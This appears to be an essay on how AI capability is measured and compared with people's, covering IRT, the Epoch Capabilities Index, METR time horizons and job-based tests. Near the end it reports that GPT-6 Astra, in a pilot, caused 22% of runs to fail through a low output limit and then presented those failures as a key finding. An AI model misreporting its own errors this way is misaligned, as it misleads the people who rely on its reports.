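The direct evidence comes mostly from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. People who agree with "I am talkative" tend to disagree with "I am quiet", but *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 56 language models by Meyer and colleagues in which models often agreed with opposite statements like these. Habits of responding, such as a tendency to agree, explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. These habits are a serious problem for personality tests but matter less for ability tests, because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve a calculus problem.

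Checking ability tests properly would require a sample of models, and it isn't obvious what the sample should represent. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them variants of a few originals. Testing all of them would be like testing 4,500 members of a few families. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether CHC-based tests measure the same properties in machines, and notes that decades of research on people can't settle it.

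### Prediction without measurement

One reply is that none of this matters if the scores predict what a system will do. An employer doesn't need to know whether a model's "working memory" resembles a person's if models with high scores handle long documents better. Reynolds agrees in principle that a score can predict something useful without measuring a single underlying ability.

Such a prediction still needs evidence, and the evidence from people doesn't carry over to models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to Reynolds, the models' test scores did not predict their ranking on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These were again tests of attitudes, but they had given fairly consistent results when the researchers reworded them, so consistency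 alone doesn't make a test a good predictor.

Nobody yet knows how well the AGI score predicts anything, because results have been published for only two models. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers still have to establish how their ten faculties relate to real-world performance. The obvious study would be to give many models both the battery and a range of real jobs, fit a formula that predicts job performance from battery scores, and then test the formula on models that weren't used to fit it.

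Even if a formula accurately predicts models' performance from their test scores, those scores might not be comparable with people's. Suppose that people who score 80 on a battery of tests complete 80% of the tasks in a job, while models with the same score complete 50%. The battery could still predict performance very well within each group, with a separate formula for each. But an employer who assumed that the same score meant the same performance could choose a model over a more capable person.

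## Placing people and machines on one ability scale

A score of 69% on a hard test can reflect more ability than 69% on an easy one, so percentages alone aren't enough to compare test-takers who faced different tasks. Psychologists use item response theory to compare students who sit different exams. It places people's abilities and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale and predicts success from the gap between them. AI researchers also use it because AI models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks.

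### How item response theory works

In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ (theta) succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of success is 50% when the latent ability θ equals the difficulty, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

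Suppose system A has an ability of 0, system B has an ability of 2, and three tasks have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. The formula gives these chances of success:

| | Easy task (−2) | Medium task (0) | Hard task (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 0) | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| System B (ability 2) | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Suppose A attempts equal numbers of easy and medium tasks, while B attempts equal numbers of medium and hard ones. Both get 69% right, although B is far more capable. The difference shows on the medium tasks, where A solves half and B solves 88%.

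With real data, the abilities and difficulties are unknown, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the results. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to both abilities and all three difficulties would leave the table unchanged, so someone has to choose where zero goes. A test-taker who gets everything right is hard to place, since a perfect score fits any ability well above the hardest task.

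The formula also makes the strong assumption that if B has more ability than A, B has a better chance of success on each task, so A can do better than B only by luck.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Old models often have no results on new benchmarks, and new models have saturated many old ones, but a benchmark that both have taken can place them on the same scale. If an old model took benchmarks X and Y, and a new one took Y and Z, their results on Y show how far apart the models are. Their other scores then show how much harder Z is than X.

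Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction from 0 to 1:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level. For example, ARC-AGI and a coding benchmark called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

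Epoch AI estimates all these values together and gives a 90% range for most models. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information. It anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, to 150.

On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) about 162. GPT-6 Astra then reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The formula predicts a WeirdML score of 59% for a model at 150 and about 91% for one at 174.

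Progress on the index has sped up. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, and that the speed-up began in April 2024. Epoch AI later analysed reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, separately from non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points per year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. Extending the faster trend to early November 2026 gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that interval.

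Epoch AI found the acceleration on three metrics but not on a fourth, based on a newer version of WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such settings. If so, the acceleration partly reflects what companies chose to train for, and an index built from other benchmarks might have risen more slowly. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it may have missed an acceleration there.

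### What an ECI score doesn't mean

Only differences between scores on Epoch AI's index have meaning, because the zero is arbitrary, as it is for IQ. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 34% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't make it 34% more capable. GPT-5's score of 150 is also unrelated to an IQ of 150. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Equal steps on the index can still correspond to very unequal steps on other measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

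Small differences between models' scores are unreliable. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, level with Gemini 4 Argon.

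The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train models for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) do this more aggressively, so these models may be further behind than their scores suggest. Developers can also publish only their best results, although Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

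A single score can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some fields, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, at 167, despite its lower general score. A specialized model can be excellent in its field and still have a low ECI. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

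### Can people have an ECI score?

The formula applies to people and models alike, but different tasks are hard for each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, skilled people without expertise in the subject score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts score 81%, and by August 2026 the best model had scored 95%. On abstract visual puzzles, most people score close to 100%, while many models do badly. A single ability score can't place a typical person below a model on one benchmark and above it on the other.

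Researchers have nevertheless fitted nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to their own version of the index. To get a single ranking, they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This makes the formula fit better, but it also removes many of the tasks where people most outperform machines, so the scale favors machines.

Estimating four abilities for each test-taker instead of one predicted scores left out of the calculation much better. With data to August 2026, models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The puzzle result is shaky because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. In four of the ten runs, the best models were still behind the average person. The analysis also came before GPT-6 Astra scored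 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Rating what each task demands

An ECI score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) avoids this by rating the tasks themselves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026).

ADeLe has a set of scales, each with a rubric describing what a task at each level requires. Some scales cover basic abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and metacognition, and others cover knowledge of different fields. The rest cover features that make a question harder without requiring a particular ability, namely its length, how unusual it is and how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o, a language model, assigns each question a level on every scale. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human raters and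 tried two other language models in its place.

The next step is to measure how often an AI model succeeds at each level of a scale. Suppose it correctly answers 95% of the questions at level 2 of a knowledge scale, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. Its ability on that scale is about 3, because item response theory usually defines ability as the level at which the chance of success is 50%. Repeating this for each scale gives an ability profile. The profile depends only on the ratings and the model's own answers, so adding other models to the data doesn't change it.

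The ratings also help check a benchmark's validity. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often make demands their designers didn't intend. For instance, a model might fail a reasoning test full of specialist terms for lack of knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, on the demand levels and a model's past results to estimate the model's chance of answering a new question correctly. They report that this works better than predictors based only on the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. A benchmark average is much less useful because it gives the same estimate for every question.

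Nothing in the method is specific to machines, so people could in principle answer the same questions and get profiles on the same scales. But the scales reflect human ideas. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such classification depends on culture, and they wanted theirs to be understandable to people. A rubric written by people may rate reading a clock as undemanding because people find it easy, and the ratings would not show that a model might fail at it.

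### Separating capability from generality

Two systems with the same average score can perform very differently. One might solve every easy task and no hard ones, while the other solves some tasks at every level of difficulty. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop both ADeLe and the C-test, had earlier worked with other colleagues on two separate measures that capture this difference. Capability is how much difficulty a system can handle in total, and generality is how consistently it handles everything up to its limit. A system can be very general in this sense without being very capable.

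Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and its generality Γ is 1 divided by a quantity called the spread, *S*:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The spread is zero when a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows as successes move from easier to harder tasks while the total stays the same. The three systems below have equal capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 4:

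| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 and nothing harder | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solves nothing up to 2 and everything harder | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

High generality makes a system easier to rely on, because anyone who knows the system's capability and a task's difficulty can predict whether it will succeed. If a system is equally likely to succeed at every level of difficulty, knowing the difficulty doesn't help.

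To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues used a version of generality that runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people, whose generality averaged 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality correlated at 0.03, so people who could handle harder mazes were about as consistent as the others.

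The difference between people and machines was clearer on letter series from the C-test. The 48 people averaged 0.45 for generality, and most of the 12 simple programs scored lower. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They could solve difficult series of that type but missed easy ones with a different pattern. On another test, which required learning by trial and error, the machines were more general than the people.

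The comparison also included animals. In a test of recognizing distorted images, people had the highest capability and generality, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. People and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest images, but none of the networks was. In another test, ten rats had to tell new smells from ones they had smelled before, with up to 72 to remember. Most of the rats had low generality, because their success depended little on the number of smells.

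These results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. They used a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity for the letter series and the number of smells for the rats. The rats' low scores might mean that the number of smells is a poor measure of what rats find difficult. Comparisons between people and language models have the same problem. If difficulty means how few people can do a task, reading clocks is easy, and misreading them lowers a model's generality. If it means how few models can do the task, reading clocks is hard, and people's generality falls when they fail at tasks that most models can do.

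In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They point out that ARC-AGI scores don't closely match how often people prefer the models' answers on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. They argue that an evaluator can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming that an inner property called intelligence causes that performance.

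This is sensible advice, but it still requires choosing tasks. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, so the result depends on the distribution, just as a universal intelligence score depends on the weights. Later they use the measure based on spread and argue that an average is not enough. A model could be more general by one measure and less general by the other.

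### Do AI models have a general factor?

It would be reasonable to summarize an AI model's ability with one number if models that did better on one task also tended to do better on others, as people do. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies that tested this by looking for common factors in the benchmark scores of many models. Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. Burnell, in earlier work with other colleagues, found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The two findings may be compatible, because correlated factors can produce a more general one, as the broad abilities do in CHC theory.

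But models could have a general factor without having a single faculty resembling intelligence. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Computing power could play the role of age for models. A model trained with more of it usually does better at translation, mathematics and history, so these scores will correlate across models even if the skills have nothing else in common. Ruan and colleagues estimate hidden capabilities that rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Similar training data could add to the effect, since most developers use much of the same web text.

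Comparing models trained with the same amount of computing power on different data could test this explanation. If the models that were better at mathematics were also better at everything else, the general factor would have to reflect more than scale.

Even if scale explains the whole pattern, the factor can still be useful for prediction. When developers build a larger model in the same way as before, its general score predicts its results on most benchmarks well. The score predicts less reliably when they train for particular skills, and such training may be why GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The factor also doesn't extend to people, because it describes how models differ from one another. Reading a clock and solving an equation might improve together from one model to the next, while people remain much better than models at one and worse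 at the other.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that all minds belong on a line from less to more intelligent. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments, but they see no neutral way to weight each kind of goal and environment.

Their argument would be weaker if a single real ability lay behind performance on very different tasks, since a scale could then measure that ability directly. They doubt that even people have one. Human vision, for example, requires extremely complex processing and seems to take intelligence, but there is little reason to think it uses the same ability as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of the scale would exclude a large part of human thinking, but including it means deciding how much weight to give it.

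Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be far better than people in some areas and far worse in others, and can make mistakes that almost no human would make. They expect AI to stay strange because it is structured differently from a brain and didn't evolve under the same pressures. On this view, AI might never be roughly human-level in every respect at once. It could become superhuman at most things while still failing at a few that people find trivial.

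One striking success or failure may not be enough to judge a system's general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. An isolated mistake is weak evidence, but a high error rate across a whole type of task is a real limitation.

The argument about weights is convincing for systems with very different strengths, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any choice of positive weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and the original GPT-4 probably come close to this case, so ranking them on one scale loses little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale discards a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly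 correlated. A scale can therefore work well for successive generations of similar models and still fail to rank a model against a person.

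## Human time and human work as the yardstick

A single scale may not rank a model against a person, but an employer can still ask whether the model could do the person's job. Another practical measure is how long a person would need to do the work the model has just done. Both comparisons use people as the unit of measurement, so the answer depends on the choice of people and work.

### "Economically valuable work"

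OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require a theory of the mind, and governments already collect data on which jobs exist and what they pay. But "most" could refer to the number of kinds of task, the hours worked or the wages paid. Suppose an economy consists of nine hours of data entry at $20 an hour and one hour of surgery at $300. A machine that can do only the data entry covers 90% of the hours but 37.5% of the wages.

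Prices also respond to the machine. Once it does data entry for almost nothing, surgery accounts for nearly all the remaining value, and the machine's share falls toward zero even though it does the same work as before. Fixing the list of jobs at a past date creates another problem, because most people in 1800 worked on farms and machines now do most of that work in rich countries. Nobody considers a combine harvester AGI, but under such a list only the charter's requirement of high autonomy rules it out.

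For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on the term AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The contract didn't define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion, which is much easier to check but depends on competitors and prices as well as on what the system can do. In April 2026 they replaced both triggers with fixed dates. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI that September, he said the term no longer affected the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, and its chief research officer said it was 80% of the way.

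Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a definition close to OpenAI's and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in the survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Part of the gap may reflect how slowly the researchers expected businesses to change, but Sarma and colleagues note that different phrasings of the same definition can also move the date by 10 to 15 years.

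### Which people?

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, called Levels of AGI, mostly uses percentiles of skilled adults:

| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants |
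| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The framework rates narrow and general systems separately, so Deep Blue can be rated Virtuoso at chess without any credit for generality. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. DeepMind's researchers rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they thought it was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks.

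"Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are fluent and literate in English. The same percentile can be a much higher standard for a rare skill than for a common one. For example, a median violinist plays the violin better than nearly every adult, while a median driver drives about as well as a typical adult.

Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 60% of practicing lawyers. It also beats the median adult, who has never drafted one, but loses to the best contract lawyer. On DeepMind's scale, it would be Competent rather than Expert. It may also lose to an ordinary law firm, where a tax specialist and a second reader can check every draft. No individual could match the best specialist in every field, so requiring AI to do so in effect compares it with an organization.

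An organization is not always a harder standard for a machine to meet than an individual. According to Huxiu, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open mathematics problems, one of them open since 1999. Yet current models fall short of individual employees on much more routine research.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as matching most human experts on most of the intellectual work people do on computers. Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI by this standard. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many. A model could therefore meet it and still be far from meeting OpenAI's definition.

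### From timing people to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the resulting metric, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability.

METR starts by paying people to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. AI models then attempt each task several times. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, with every attempt marked as a pass or a fail.

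The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results. It is the logistic curve from item response theory, except that the logarithm of human time replaces a difficulty estimated from the models' own results. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

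Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of three lengths. It succeeds at eight of the 30-minute tasks, five of the two-hour tasks and two of the eight-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly when *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve also predicts a 67% chance of success on one-hour tasks, a 33% chance on four-hour tasks and a 99% horizon of 73 seconds.

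METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This is a serious gap for anyone who needs near-perfect reliability, because a two-hour horizon at 50% is very weak evidence of how often the model fails on five-minute tasks.

AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task in mind would learn more by giving it to the model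 a few times than by looking up the model's horizon.

METR also excludes long jobs that are collections of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system is different because each fix may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

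### How long are the horizons?

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. A manager who heard only the 50% figure might give the model two days of work, but would have to limit tasks to about an hour to get four successes out of five.

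After METR corrected a calculation error in March, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans more than 14 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally but still thinks it shows that progress was faster than expected. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon would grow from the previous model's roughly five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026.

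The main reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) suite take people eight hours or more. Many of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates rather than measurements. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a lack of long tasks can affect an estimate. It estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on questions with very short answers, when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. The original estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, between two and 96 hours long, and assuming that Astra would fail them all cut it to about 19 minutes. The estimate changed this much without new evidence about Astra because the original data had too few failures at long lengths to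 determine where the success curve should fall.

METR tried to fix the shortage in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter a great deal for automating AI research, but they are hard to measure in hours, because a model that can't tell good work from bad may not succeed even with more time.

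The measured speed of progress depends on the period and the tasks. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the period since 2024, it estimated a doubling time of 109 days, which fell to 89 when it revised the set of tasks in January 2026. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model hadn't changed. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and an 89-day one by about 17, so extrapolations from the two soon differ widely.

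Equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for models. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason not to treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. Outside that range, human time tracked difficulty for the models fairly well.

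### Whose hours are they?

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, object to METR's practice of giving a single completion time for each task, since people differ so much in speed. They object more broadly to the single "human performance" score that most benchmarks report, because a model that scores 20% better than the average person could be at the 60th percentile or above everyone, depending on how widely people's scores are spread. They want evaluators to publish the whole distribution, or at least results for two groups at different levels, and to test people and models under similar conditions. Conditions differed on ARC-AGI-2, for instance, where people could earn more by skipping puzzles that looked hard.

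Publishing distributions is sensible and mostly means releasing data that evaluators already have, but collecting more data is expensive. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's own test, a game about working out the physics of a fictional universe, takes people five to 50 hours, and they have very little human data for it.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times affect METR's results. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling all the human times would double every model's horizon but leave the doubling time the same. An error that grows with task length could change it. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had stronger people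 on its harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but couldn't test this without more data.

Failed attempts also make it harder to estimate how long tasks take. Excluding very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in METR's original data. METR leaves failures out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone runs out of time after eight hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The true horizons are probably between METR's estimates and these higher ones, since some of the people who failed had given up.

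METR holds models to the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops below people's. If a model and people both succeed 40% of the time on 16-hour tasks, the model matches people at that length, even though 16 hours is beyond its 50% horizon.

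By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* doesn't treat this as proof of superhuman ability. METR has acknowledged that the people it paid had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest ones, the horizon would drop to 35.9 minutes. The model's curve and the human curve must be very close together, so a modest change in either can move the point where they cross from half an hour to hundreds of thousands of years, or back. The measure is fair in principle but would need far better human data than METR has.

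*(Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old.)

Familiarity with the work may matter more than any of this. METR's participants are new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to fix a bug and the engineer who wrote the code needs 20 minutes. A model that can only just fix the bug has a two-hour horizon when measured against the newcomer and a 20-minute horizon when measured against the engineer. The newcomer is the fairer comparison for ability, because the model hasn't seen the code before either. An employer who already has the engineer would care more about the engineer's time.

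Tools have a similar effect. METR generally gives people the same tools as the models. If people could also use the latest AI assistants, as many programmers now do, the human times would shrink with each new release, and a model could improve without its horizon getting longer.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the common reading of METR's results as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR also warns against that reading. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. When METR graded AI work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance fell substantially.

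### Tests on real jobs

Some evaluators compare the finished work directly instead of converting performance into hours. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

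Each task comes with the necessary files and instructions, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or respond to feedback. An 83% rate therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of a job. The rate also doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. A model that writes slightly better reports in 83 of 100 tasks and invents the figures in the other 17 gets the same score as one that loses those 17 narrowly.

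The Remote Labor Index, from the same year, produced very different results. It uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and video production. Its automation rate is the share of projects for which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as acceptable as the freelancer's. A commenter on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) gives the early results. Across 240 projects in 23 fields, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

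Those results predate every model in this year's comparisons, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are still useful for comparison with GDPval's results from the same autumn, because AI came close to parity with professionals on GDPval but failed almost everything on the other test. The difference probably comes mostly from which kinds of professional work each test includes. A model that writes a decent report may be unable to deliver a working set of animation files.

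Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval shouldn't choose its fields by their share of the economy. Many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2, so they prefer fields where better models will have the most impact. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GDPx is a reasonable way to track the best models, but it can't show what share of human work AI can do, because it excludes the fields where better models would matter least.

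Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 version, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with work that met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

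Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work may not help much.

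The 17-point gap is striking, but the test has only 11 tasks of equal weight. Each counts for about nine points, so very different results on two or three tasks could produce a gap of that size. GDPx, published the same month, ranks the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first despite weak software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because the tests cover different work. An employer should probably give more weight to whichever test is closer to the job.

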